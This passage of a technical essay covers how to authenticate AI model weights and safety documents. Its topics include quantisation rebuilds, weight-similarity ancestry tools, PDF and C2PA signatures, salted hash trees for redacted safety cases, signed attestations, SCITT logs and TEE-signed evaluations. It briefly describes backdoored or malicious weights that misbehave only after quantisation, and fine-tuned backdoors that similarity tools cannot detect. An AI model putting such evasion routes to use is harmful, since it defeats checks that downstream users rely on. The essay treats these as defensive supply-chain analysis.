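A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256. If the converter alters 100 of them, the rebuilder has to check about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the model, for a 95% chance of catching the change. To have the same chance of catching a single altered block, she would have to check 95% of the model. She also has to authenticate the source weights for every block she checks, and with an ordinary digest that requires downloading the whole original. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend a full rebuild. A statistical comparison with a rebuilt copy can miss small, targeted changes, so it cannot replace an exact match.

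The manifest doesn't protect the engineer from malicious source weights. Somebody can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once an honest converter has quantised it. Every rebuild will match, because the conversion was faithful. A converter can also deliberately choose a harmful calibration file. The manifest identifies the file and a rebuilder can repeat the result, but neither shows that the file was harmless. The engineer therefore has to test the quantised copy itself and not rely on good results from the full-precision model.

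A faithfully quantised copy can also be useless. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 quantised and full-precision files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched, so nobody had corrupted or tampered with those files. They were small models quantised to very low precision, apparently without a calibration file. Adding one raised one model's scores at three levels of precision from 0 to between 76 and 113 tasks.

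An earlier version of Patodiya's study called some of these files defective conversions because it compared them with copies other people had made by a different recipe. The rebuilds corrected that mistake and are further evidence that files with no record of their build environment can be reproducible.

Test results therefore apply only to the copy that was tested. *MemVanta* (2026), a paper about running quantised models on ordinary processors, makes the same point about speed tests. It calls the phrase "same model" insufficient when several conversions exist, and recommends recording the exact file name, size and digest.

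### Tools that estimate common ancestry

If the person who converted a copy published nothing useful about it and can't be reached, the engineer can use one of several tools to estimate which model it came from by comparing weights. Cisco's open-source Model Provenance Kit first compares the architectures of the copy and a possible original. If that doesn't settle the question, it compares five features of the weights and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.70 or more counts as a sign of common origin.

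One of the five features is the cosine similarity between the weights of corresponding layers. For two lists of weights a and b, this is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²)

The cosine similarity between two models' lists of weights equals 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and it is close to 0 for independently trained models. Quantisation changes each weight only slightly, so the similarity between a quantised copy and its parent stays high.

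Cisco tested the kit on 55 pairs of related models and 56 pairs of unrelated ones, and the kit misclassified 4 of the 111. The company attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4. That would explain why the kit missed some related pairs, but Help Net Security gives its precision as 98.1%, which implies that it also classified one unrelated pair as related.

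*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a similar tool that reads only samples of the weights. For a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B, the tool read 149 MB of a 4.4 GB file. The copy had a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. Such a result is very strong evidence of ancestry, and the engineer can get it in a couple of minutes without anybody's cooperation.

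A high similarity score is not evidence that the copy is unaltered. Bin Adil and Aamir also tested a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Its similarity to the original was 0.9998, higher than that of the quantised Mistral copy, and the tool mislabelled it as a quantised copy. They warn that at four bits and below, the tool can't reliably tell a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. A converter who fine-tuned a model to add a backdoor and then quantised it might therefore get the same score as an honest converter. The strongest conclusion they allow is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from a given model.

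Even a claim that two models share an ancestor needs a baseline, such as the similarity between unrelated models. KoreaTechDesk reports that the head of Sionic AI, a Korean company, accused its competitor Upstage of basing Solar Open 100B on a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside the network. Sionic AI's later analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, explains that these weights are mostly positive in many models, which inflates the similarity between any two of them.

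The effect shows up with only three weights. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) follow opposite patterns, yet their cosine similarity is 2.98 / 3.02, or about 0.99. Subtracting the average of 1.0 from each weight changes the similarity to −1. A score of 0.97 or 0.99 therefore means little without scores from models known to be unrelated for comparison.

A signature, by contrast, is either valid for a file or not. The tools are more useful for investigating models that nobody signed, or for checking a claim about a model's origin. Hugging Face lets uploaders name their model's parent but doesn't require or verify this information. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models.

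### Fine-tuned and merged models

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the result. The fine-tuner can sign the new model together with a statement that gives the original model's digest. If a volunteer then quantises the fine-tuned model, the volunteer also needs to sign the quantised copy and name the fine-tuned model as its source, so that the engineer can follow the signatures back to the developer's original.

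Each signature in the chain identifies who is responsible for one step, but the engineer still has to ask whether anybody can check that step by repeating it:

| Step | What an outsider needs | Can the outsider expect identical bytes? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the file format at full precision | The source weights and the converter's version | Yes, in the one case Liu and Tsai tested |
| Quantising | The source weights, recipe, calibration file and build environment | Often, for recent releases of llama.cpp |
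| Merging | The parent models, their proportions, the method and any random choices | Probably, with the same software and settings |
| Fine-tuning | The parent model, training data, settings and similar hardware | Rarely |

Merging means combining the weights of several models, usually by taking a weighted average. An outsider can repeat this arithmetic, as with quantisation, with the same risk of rounding differences. Bin Adil and Aamir showed that the proportions can also be recovered from the weights. For a model that its author had made from three others in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they calculated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The result supports the author's account of the merge, but the method depends on having the right list of candidate parents and can't authenticate the file.

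With fine-tuning, the engineer mostly has to trust the fine-tuner. She has to trust less if the fine-tuner publishes an adapter instead of a complete new model. The large original file then stays exactly as the developer released it, and she can check it against the developer's signature. The fine-tuner's signature covers only the adapter. A malicious adapter can still change the model's behaviour completely, but she knows which file to investigate and can remove it.

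A chain of signatures also helps if the developer withdraws the original model because of a flaw. The hospital can search its records for the original's digest and find every fine-tuned and quantised copy whose maker named it as a parent. The search will miss copies whose makers didn't name the original, and a similarity tool may be the only way to look for those.

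## Signing system cards and safety cases

Developers normally release a model with changed weights as a new model, but they often correct a safety document by posting a new file on their website under the same title. They may also give a regulator a fuller version than they publish. Anyone who signs these documents has to allow for both practices.

Safety cases normally change over time. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of a system's development until they retire the system. They criticise much of the work on frontier AI for concentrating on deployment. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn against mistaking a safety case for the written report, because its value lies in how people think about and manage risk. A publisher can sign only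 the report. Habli and colleagues also note that safety cases can degenerate into paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

### What a reader can check in one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5.5 is a typical recent example, though no longer the company's newest. (The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews a later one.) A reader who wants to authenticate the Opus 5.5 card has little to work with:

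| Item | What a reader finds |
|---|---|
| Web address | Links from Anthropic's announcement and from an outside evaluator |
| Date | 22 September 2026, on the title page |
| Version number | None found |
| Change log | None found at the front, where Anthropic puts it in other cards |
| Published digest | None found |
| Digital signature | None found |

A signature embedded in a PDF doesn't appear in the document's text, so a reader should open the file in a program that lists signatures before concluding that it is unsigned.

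METR (2026), an organisation that tested the model before its release, links to a file whose web address contains 40 hexadecimal digits. These may be the file's digest from SHA-1, an older hash function whose digests are that length. A reader can check by computing the file's SHA-1 digest with one command and comparing the two. If they match, METR's page holds a record of the file's exact bytes on a site that Anthropic doesn't run. The record would be fairly weak, because since 2017 people have been able to make different files with the same SHA-1 digest.

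Readers can check one passage of the card without cryptography. METR drafted a summary of its own tests, let Anthropic review and edit it, and approved the final text. METR also published that text on its own site, so readers can compare it with the copy in the card. This checks only METR's summary, not the results of Anthropic's own tests.

### Documented changes after publication

Anthropic usually puts a dated change log at the front of a card it has revised. Readers need one because an authentic copy of an earlier version may contain false statements that the developer later corrected. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that the company had trained the model on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Anthropic corrected this on 24 November 2025, because the training data had also included the public test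 puzzles. It replaced the original chart's scores on those test puzzles with scores on a set it had not used for training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 exists in at least three copies at different addresses, all with "February 2026" on the title page. One has no change log, another lists changes from 6 and 10 February, and the latest adds a revised score from 17 February. Most of the changes are trivial, such as a benchmark result that went from 70.7% to 70.6%. But Anthropic also inserted the word "frontier" before "models" in its description of a commitment covering "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", explaining that this was what it had promised in the earlier card. The new wording covers fewer models, so two people who cite the February 2026 card may be quoting different promises.

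A small correction can also matter to anyone repeating a test. In June 2026, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" for one evaluation in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8.

Other revisions follow changes to the product. The log for the card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists several, according to an unofficial copy on GitHub. Anthropic rewrote its description of one group of safeguards, which now switch to an Opus model when they activate, and deleted a footnote about the previous version. The earlier card may have been accurate for the safeguards in place when Anthropic published it. (The unofficial copy has its own authentication problem, since a reader can confirm it only by finding the official card and comparing them.)

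There is much less evidence of changes made without notice. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that tracks companies' published documents, recorded a change to the web page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card on 11 August. OpenAI had only replaced a link in the list of further reading, but that would still have changed the page's digest, which is a good reason to sign a separate document rather than a web page.

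ConductAtlas also recorded a change to the Claude Sonnet 5 card on 14 July and treated it as a routine refresh. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model exists at two addresses. Both copies are dated 30 June, and neither has a change log. The text extracted from them differs in length by one character (248,777 versus 248,776), which the extraction itself could have caused. This doesn't establish that Anthropic quietly altered a claim, but a reader with only one copy can't tell whether it is the version Anthropic currently endorses.

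### What a secure connection proves

When the engineer opens a system card on the developer's website, her browser checks a certificate for the site's domain name. She then knows that a server entitled to use that name sent the file and that nobody altered it in transit, though an intruder may have replaced it on the server beforehand. This is often enough for a reader who only wants to see what is on the official site today.

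She loses even this assurance once she saves the file, because the PDF on her disk contains no record of the connection. Recording the encrypted traffic wouldn't let her prove to anyone else where the file came from. Her browser and the server authenticate the traffic with secret keys that both hold, so she could have fabricated the recording, just as any of the three organisations with a shared MAC key could have written the safety case.

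If someone downloads a system card and emails it to a colleague, the colleague must trust the sender about where it came from. The colleague could download the card again, but the developer may have revised it since. They could also compare it with a dated copy in a public web archive, but would then have to trust the archive.

### Detached signatures, PDF signatures and C2PA

The developer could sign the whole PDF and publish a detached signature, which is a small separate file like the ones NVIDIA and IBM provide with their models. The model-signing tool could sign a card and its appendices together as one folder. But people email the PDF without the signature file, and the recipient may never learn that the signature existed. The check will also fail if somebody has only compressed the PDF or saved it again in another program.

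A PDF can instead carry its signature inside the file. The signature can't cover itself, so the signing program leaves a gap for it and signs everything on either side. Suppose the finished file is 5,000,000 bytes long and the gap starts at byte 4,980,000 and takes up 16,384 bytes. The PDF records the signed bytes as two ranges, each with a starting point and a length:

[0, 4980000, 4996384, 3616]

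The first range runs from the start of the file to the gap, and the second covers the remaining 3,616 bytes. A verifier hashes both ranges together and checks the signature in the gap against the result.

PDF programs can save a change by adding it to the end of the file, leaving the earlier bytes unchanged. If a colleague adds 40,000 bytes of comments to the card, the signature on the first 5,000,000 bytes is still valid. The format allows additions so that a second person can sign, or an archive can add a trusted timestamp or proof that nobody had revoked the certificate. The publisher can specify which additions to allow: none, only completed forms and further signatures, or comments as well.

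However, bytes added to the end of a signed PDF can also change what the reader sees. They can include a new version of page 12 and an instruction to display it in place of the signed one, which remains in the file but is hidden. A good program warns the reader that the document changed after signing and lets her open the signed version, but programs have often failed to do this. In 2019, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum reported that they could make 21 of 22 PDF viewers show a valid signature on a manipulated document.

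The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) offers another format, which it developed mainly for images and video. A C2PA manifest is broader than NVIDIA's signed list of files. It holds statements about a file, including a digest of the contents, and the publisher signs a claim that contains a digest of each statement. The manifest can also list "ingredients", the earlier files the publisher used to make this one. For example, version 3 of a system card could list version 2 as an ingredient.

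C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies this to models and datasets. Plain text and binary files have no place for a manifest, so a publisher stores it in a "sidecar", a separate file that gives the address of the file it describes. C2PA suggests that a model's manifest could one day include its model card as an ingredient. The guidance doesn't cover PDFs, but C2PA's main technical specification allows a publisher to embed a manifest in one. One of the guidance's examples labels a digest as SHA-1, so publishers shouldn't copy the examples unchanged.

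| Format | Bytes covered | After somebody adds a comment | After somebody emails the PDF alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached signature | The whole file | Check fails | Signature is lost |
| Signature inside the PDF | The signed version, except the gap | Signed version still valid, and the program should report the addition | Signature stays with the file |
| C2PA manifest inside the PDF | The file, except the manifest | Check fails | Manifest stays with the file |
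| C2PA sidecar | The whole file | Check fails | Manifest is lost, unless the recipient can find it online |

For a public system card, the developer could embed a signature in the PDF and then publish a detached signature for the finished file. Most readers would use the embedded signature, which many can already check with software they have. Someone with more at stake, such as a regulator, could use the detached signature and wouldn't have to rely on how a PDF viewer handles additions made after the PDF was signed.

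### What European law requires and presumes

Article 47 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires a signature on one kind of safety document. The provider of a high-risk AI system must draw up a "written machine readable, physical or electronically signed EU declaration of conformity". In it, the provider states that the system meets the Act's requirements and takes responsibility for that claim. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years and give national authorities a copy on request.

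This duty does not apply yet. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026, but just before then an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

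The article doesn't require cryptography, since it allows a physical signature and doesn't specify what kind of electronic signature a provider must use. Under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services (Regulation 910/2014), an electronic signature is any electronic data that a person attaches to other data in order to sign. A name typed at the bottom of a declaration might therefore qualify, even though anyone could have typed it.

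eIDAS gives much more weight to a qualified electronic seal. A seal is the counterpart of a signature for a company or other legal person. To count as qualified, it needs a certificate from a provider that a national authority supervises, and the company has to create it with an approved device. Article 35 then gives the seal a presumption that the data are intact and that their stated origin is correct. In a dispute over a sealed document, a court starts from the position that the company issued exactly those bytes, and whoever denies it has to produce evidence. The presumption doesn't extend to whether the document is true.

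A court can't reject a seal merely because it is electronic or falls short of the qualified standard. But a party relying on a non-qualified seal gets no presumption and has to persuade the court that the method is sound. A company that signed a system card through Sigstore would probably be in that position.

Neither law requires a developer to sign a voluntary system card or safety case. Article 47 covers only one specific declaration for high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to a general-purpose model's card, even if another company builds the model into a high-risk product and has to sign a declaration for that product. eIDAS doesn't require anyone to use a seal, but its presumption applies to any type of document. If a developer chose to put a qualified seal on its system card, it could rely on the presumption, and so could a reader who wanted to hold the developer to what the card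 says.

System cards are also becoming less voluntary. Anthropic writes in the Sonnet 5 card that it has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law lets a developer publish some required disclosures in a system card, but it doesn't require a signature either.

### An old version passed off as current

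Suppose a developer signs and publishes version 1 of a system card on 2 March, reporting that its model refused 99% of harmful requests. It then finds a mistake in the calculation, and on 16 April it signs and publishes version 2 with the correct figure, 91%. On 25 April, a reseller who wants the hospital to buy the model sends the engineer version 1 with its signature. The signature is valid, and a trusted timestamp would be too, because the developer did sign that card in March. Revoking the key isn't a sensible answer, because that would also affect version 2 and everything else the developer signed with that key.

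The engineer needs a separate signed statement of which version is current. The developer can provide an index of all the versions:

| Version | Date | Digest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | 4f1c… | Superseded, refusal rate was wrong |
| 2 | 16 April | a07e… | Current |

The index also needs its own number and expiry date. Suppose the developer signs a new index every week, and an extra one whenever it publishes a new version. The index above is number 9, issued on 23 April and valid until 30 April. The engineer checks its signature with the key she already trusts, confirms that the index hasn't expired, and looks up the digest of her card.

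| What the reseller sends | What the engineer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 with index 9 | The index lists the card as superseded | Rejected |
| Version 1 with index 7, valid until 20 April | The index has expired | Rejected |
| Version 1 with index 7 and a later expiry date written in | The signature on the index is invalid | Rejected |
| Version 1 with no index | Nothing shows which version is current | Rejected, if she insists on an index |

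The reseller could have succeeded a week earlier. On 18 April, index 7 was still valid and listed version 1 as current, although version 2 had come out two days before. The engineer's software could have rejected index 7 for its lower number if it had already received index 8, but if this was her first check, nothing would have warned her. The expiry date therefore limits how long the deception can last, but only if her computer's clock is right.

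A daily index would reduce the limit to one day, but the developer would then need a key that a machine can use every day without supervision. Such a key is easier to steal than one in a safe. Systems for distributing software updates address this by using two keys. The developer signs the list of versions with a key it keeps offline, and a server uses a second key to sign a short daily statement that index 9 is the latest. Someone who steals the second key can keep presenting an old index as current, but can't add a false card to the list.

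An index would also expose silent edits. If the developer changed one character in the posted PDF, the file's digest would no longer be on the list and every reader's check would fail, unless the developer added an entry for the new file. The developer might also try to remove an embarrassing version from the list. If each index includes the digest of the previous one, anyone who kept an old index can see that the later ones don't follow from it. The developer could still show the hospital one index and the regulator another, so it should also enter each index in a public transparency log.

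Anthropic already publishes much of this information. It lists its system cards with an address for each model, and the change logs explain many of the revisions. Adding dates and digests for every version and signing the list would complete it. The documents also refer to one another. According to the Sonnet 5 card, a system card describes how a new model changes the company's latest Risk Report, which covers all its models. If the card cited that report by its digest, readers would know exactly which version Anthropic meant.

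Superseded versions should stay available. In a dispute about what the developer told its customers in March, version 1 is the document that matters.

### A public version with passages left out

Safety documents may describe how testers got past a model's safeguards, and developers have good reason not to publish that. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 links to a file called "Redacted Risk Report". California's law permits redactions to protect things like trade secrets and public safety, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

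Redacting a document invalidates an ordinary signature because it changes the signed bytes. The developer could sign the full version for the regulator and the redacted one for the public, but the two signatures wouldn't prove that the remaining text is the same in both. The developer could tell the public in section 4 that the model is safe for hospitals and tell the regulator something more cautious in that section, and both signatures would still be valid.

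A hash tree connects them. Suppose a safety case has four sections: the scope (S₁), the refusal tests (S₂), the result of the cyberattack tests (S₃) and the conclusion (S₄). The developer wants to withhold S₃. It first picks a random number of 128 bits for each section, called a salt, and hashes each section together with its salt:

h₁ = H(r₁ ‖ S₁), h₂ = H(r₂ ‖ S₂), h₃ = H(r₃ ‖ S₃), h₄ = H(r₄ ‖ S₄)

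It then joins the digests in pairs, as Rekor does with its log entries:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The developer signs the root once, along with the document's title and version number.

| | The regulator receives | The public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1, scope | Text and salt | Text and salt |
| Section 2, refusal tests | Text and salt | Text and salt |
| Section 3, cyberattack result | Text and salt | The digest h₃ |
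| Section 4, conclusion | Text and salt | Text and salt |
| Signature on the root | The same signature | The same signature |

The regulator computes all four digests. A member of the public computes h₁, h₂ and h₄, takes h₃ as given, and should arrive at the same root. If the signature is valid and the roots match, the three public sections are word for word what the regulator has. The regulator has to compare its root with the published one, because the developer could have built and signed a different tree for each.

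The salts are necessary because people can often guess a short passage. Suppose S₃ consists of the sentence "The model completed 13 of 40 simulated cyberattacks." Without a salt, h₃ would be the plain digest of that sentence, and a reader who guessed the wording could try every number from 0 to 40, hash the 41 sentences and find the match in well under a second. With an unknown salt, she would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for each sentence. A longer section needs a salt too, because anyone with a leaked draft could otherwise use h₃ to confirm that the draft was genuine.

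Each section needs its own salt. If all four shared one, the public would receive it with section 1 and could use it to test guesses about section 3. The developer should also choose new salts for every version. If it reused r₃ and h₃ stayed the same, readers could tell that the hidden result hadn't changed.

The public digest also prevents the developer from later replacing section 3 with a milder passage. To do that, it would need a different text and salt with the same digest, which would be a collision in the hash function. If an inspector asks for the withheld section four years later, the developer has to produce the original text and salt, and the inspector can check them against the public version from the day of release.

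None of this tells the public whether the developer had a good reason to withhold the section. The regulator can read it and judge. Redaction also becomes coarse if each section is a single unit, since one dangerous sentence could take ten harmless pages with it. The developer can make every paragraph a separate unit instead. For 2,000 paragraphs, the salts would take up 32,000 bytes. It would have to build the tree from the text of the paragraphs and not from the PDF, where the same text can be stored in many ways. (Drawing a black box over a passage in a PDF is worse still, because the words may remain underneath for anyone to copy.)

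Anyone with the salts can remove sections, not just the developer. A critic could circulate the refusal tests without the scope section that qualifies them, and the signature would still be valid. The developer can prevent this by including a list of removable sections in the signed data. If only section 3 is on the list, a verifier would accept a copy without it but reject one without section 1.

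Some people would rather be free to quote from a card. thezvi quotes passages from Anthropic's cards in his reviews, and a reader who wants to check one has to find it in the original. With a hash tree, he could attach the passage's salt and a few digests, and the reader could confirm that the passage came from the signed card, though not that he had quoted it fairly. The developer could allow this by having verifiers label these copies as extracts instead of rejecting them.

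## Tying a safety document to the weights it describes

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at one point in training) on 2 March, and an outside evaluator tests it. The developer writes the results into a safety case and signs the document. The developer then trains the model for another fortnight to make it follow instructions better, and signs and releases the new weights on 20 March. The hospital engineer downloads the new weights and the safety case. Both files are the latest versions and carry the developer's valid signatures, but the safety case describes the 2 March checkpoint, which she doesn't have.

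A safety document can describe different weights from the ones released without any deceit. In December 2024, OpenAI wrote in the system card for its o1 model that outside testing and its own tests for catastrophic risks had used a near-final checkpoint, and that it considered the results applicable to the release. Readers knew about the difference only because OpenAI disclosed it.

An engineer checking that a safety document describes a particular set of weights needs a signed statement saying so, with a digest of each. Separate signatures under one key show only that the same party issued both files. A matching model name isn't enough either, because a developer may use one name for several checkpoints. Without the statement, a reseller could pair one model's reassuring safety case with another model from the same developer, and both signatures would still be valid.

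### Three kinds of claim

CoSAI sorts the claims that people might sign about a model into three kinds:

| Kind | General form | Example | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this digest, as attested by A | The files IBM released have digest 9b3e… | Compute the digest |
| Provenance | Process P made model X from inputs I, as attested by A | A volunteer quantised this copy from IBM's weights | Repeat the process, where possible |
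| Property | Model X has property P, as attested by A | The model completed 13 of 40 simulated cyberattacks | Rerun the test |

The words "as attested by A" matter most for property claims, because few readers can rerun the tests. CoSAI writes that if the signature is valid, consumers "can believe the information contained in the attestation", but this follows only if they already trust A on the subject. A hospital might trust a developer to identify its own files and still want another party to attest to how the model behaves.

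The link between a safety case and a model is a kind of property claim: that the developer has assessed this model in this document. CoSAI suggests that a publisher could add a model card as an extra field in the model's own signed statement, but the publisher would then have to sign the model again after every correction to the card. If the card has a separate attestation instead, the publisher can replace that attestation without re-signing the model.

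### A sample attestation

The developer's attestation might contain the following:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | Digest 9b3e… (W), covering the weights, configuration, tokeniser and chat template |
| Document | Digest 5d20… (D), "Safety case, version 1" |
| Claim | This document is our safety case for this model |
| Model tested | Digest 9b3e…, the same as the release |
| Signer | The developer's release key |
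| Date | 20 March |

W is the model's root hash. It covers the smaller files as well as the weights because a different chat template could change the test results. If the safety case also relies on filters outside the model, the attestation should identify their versions.

The engineer computes W from her copy of the model and D from her copy of the safety case. She checks the signature with the key she already trusts, then compares both digests with the signed ones. If she has the weights from 20 March and a statement about the checkpoint from 2 March, the model digests differ. This shows that the safety case is about a different model, though it doesn't show that hers is unsafe.

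The "model tested" field lets a developer disclose that the evaluator tested an earlier checkpoint. C2PA recommends treating each checkpoint as a separate asset, with a record that identifies the previous checkpoint and the training data. An engineer could then trace the release back to the tested checkpoint, though she would be relying on the developer's word. She would still have to judge how much two weeks of training might have changed the model.

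### A document that contains its own package's digest

People often share a PDF without its attestation, so the safety case itself should also include the model's digest. If the developer packages the safety case with the weights and prints the whole package's digest in the safety case, the printed digest won't match the finished package, because adding it changes the package. Updating the printed digest changes the package again.

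Trying other values won't help. With a 256-bit hash function, each value has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching the digest of the package that contains it. (For any given text, there is also about a 37% chance that no value works at all.)

The developer can avoid the loop by working in this order:

1. Compute W from the model files, leaving out the documents.
2. Write W into the safety case and finish the PDF.
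3. Compute D from the finished PDF.
4. Sign a statement that contains W and D, and store it as a separate file.

The model's own signature doesn't cover the safety case, but this statement protects it through D. A corrected document needs a new D and a new statement, but W stays the same.

If a system card contains the digest of a risk report, the risk report can't also contain the digest of that system card, because adding it would change the risk report's own digest. The developer can instead cite the older document in the newer one and sign a statement that lists both.

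### What the developer, evaluator and auditor each sign

A safety case often combines several organisations' work, and one signature from the developer doesn't show who stands behind which part. Each organisation can sign its own attestation about the same W:

| Signer | What it might sign | What it takes responsibility for | What it doesn't vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | "D is our safety case for W" | The whole argument and its conclusion | – |
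| Evaluator | "We tested W on 21–25 March, and it completed 13 of 40 simulated cyberattacks" | How it ran the tests and reported the results | Whether 13 of 40 is acceptable |
| Auditor | "We reviewed D and its supporting records against this standard" | The quality of its review | Results it didn't reproduce |

The evaluator should compute the digest W from the weights it loads. If it copies the digest from the developer's email, its signature adds no evidence beyond the developer's claim about which model it tested. An evaluator that reaches the model only through the developer's servers should say so in its attestation and leave the developer to vouch for the digest.

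Separate signatures also make forgery harder. A thief with the developer's key could sign a false safety case but couldn't produce the evaluator's attestation. This protects the engineer only if she requires an attestation from an evaluator she chose in advance.

CoSAI expects other parties to be able to add claims about a model as separate attestations, without the publisher's involvement. An evaluator could therefore sign an unfavourable result. But the developer controls its download page and could post favourable attestations while leaving out critical ones.

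### SCITT's public record of statements

A public log makes unfavourable statements easier to find. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, sets out the general design of the Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The design works for statements about any product.

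An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its registration rules, adds it to a transparency log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof like Rekor's. The service doesn't need to process the statement's contents, which the issuer may encrypt, so a receipt isn't evidence that the statement is true.

Each statement has a subject, a label that groups statements about the same thing. If the developer, the evaluator and the auditor all used W as the subject, the engineer could search for W and find the critical attestation too. Issuers have to agree on the label, and W is convenient because anyone with the weights can compute it. The search would still miss statements registered with another service or never registered.

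Under the published design, each statement has one issuer. At the working group's July meeting, engineers from Microsoft and Arm proposed joint statements, in which several parties sign the same text and the service checks every signature (IETF slides, 2026). Their example was firmware that a component maker, a device maker and a company's IT authority all approve. A joint statement would suit a safety case less well, because an evaluator who signed the whole text would appear to endorse the developer's conclusion.

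The basic standards are new:

| Part | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Architecture (RFC 9943) | Published in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard |
| Format for receipts (RFC 9942) | Published on 30 June |
| Signing a document's digest in place of the document (RFC 9995) | Published on 13 July |
| Interface for sending statements to a service | Approved, with the editors |
| Receipts for one particular type of log | On the agenda for final review on 17 December |

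The second and third of these standards came from a neighbouring group. RFC 9995 is useful for a confidential safety case because the developer can register the document's digest without giving the service the text.

The IETF's status page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, also listed 39 related drafts, many of them about AI agents. One, from 2 November, covers the release of model weights, and another covers evaluation criteria set before a test. Anyone can submit these drafts, so being listed doesn't mean the IETF endorses them.

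### The draft on a model's whole life cycle

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed statements from a model's training data to its individual answers. The developer signs a Merkle root of the training documents, then a digest of the weights. Whoever quantises the model signs a statement about the quantised copy. The operator signs a statement that ties a key to one running copy of the model, and uses that key to sign each answer. Each statement contains the digest of the previous one, so an auditor can work backwards from an answer to the training data.

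The chain has no place for a safety case or test results. The developer could add them with a separate attestation like the sample above, because Sharif's statement about the weights already contains their digest.

Several links also depend entirely on the signer's honesty. In Sharif's example, the developer declares in the training-data statement that it has licences for all the documents and that a screening method flagged none as poisoned. An auditor can confirm that a particular document belongs to the signed collection, but can't tell from the digests whether the licence is genuine or the screening was effective.

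Sharif works for a security company and submitted the draft as an individual. He, not the IETF, marked it as intended for the standards track. The draft is dated 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October, and no later version seems to have appeared.

### Evaluation results signed by hardware

If a developer tests its own model, readers usually have to trust its account of the result. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, proposed having the processor sign the result instead. Their system runs the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine's software can't alter. For an accuracy test, it works as follows:

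1. An approved program reads the model M and the test set T into protected memory, hashing each as it reads.
2. The program runs the model on the test set and calculates the accuracy *a*.
3. The processor signs the result together with a digest of the program that produced it.

The signed result has the form

Sign(H(M), H(T), a)

Because the program hashes the files as it loads them, nobody can swap one between the hashing and the test. A verifier checks the processor maker's certificate, confirms that the program is on a list of approved ones, and compares H(M) with the digest of the model in question. She doesn't need to see the weights. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a computation was correct using only mathematics, would also keep the weights secret, but Duddu and colleagues considered such proofs too slow for most models.

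They tested six small models on an Intel processor. Their timings for the smallest and the largest give the following results:

| Task | Time in the TEE before hashing and signing | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test, 12,290 parameters | 9.72 s | 0.034 s | 0.35% |
| Accuracy test, 14.7 million parameters | 22.3 min | 1.27 s | 0.1% |
| One answer, 12,290 parameters | 0.75 ms | 29.7 ms | About 3,950% |
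| One answer, 14.7 million parameters | 352 ms | 127 ms | 36% |

(The paper gives 0.19% and 55% for the larger model, apparently because its authors divided by the time for a smaller one.)

Signing a whole test adds almost no time. Signing a single answer takes the processor about 30 milliseconds, which is long compared with the smallest model's response time of under one millisecond but would hardly matter for a chatbot that takes several seconds to reply. Duddu and colleagues suggest having the processor certify an ordinary signing key once, then using that key to sign every answer. They report that this would still increase response time by 0.17% to 1.17%, but their timings give 17% to 117%, so they seem to have forgotten to multiply by 100.

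These percentages exclude the overhead of using a TEE itself. Testing the accuracy of a 2-million-parameter model on 12,500 film reviews took nearly two hours. The results therefore provide little evidence about how practical the method would be for a large language model.

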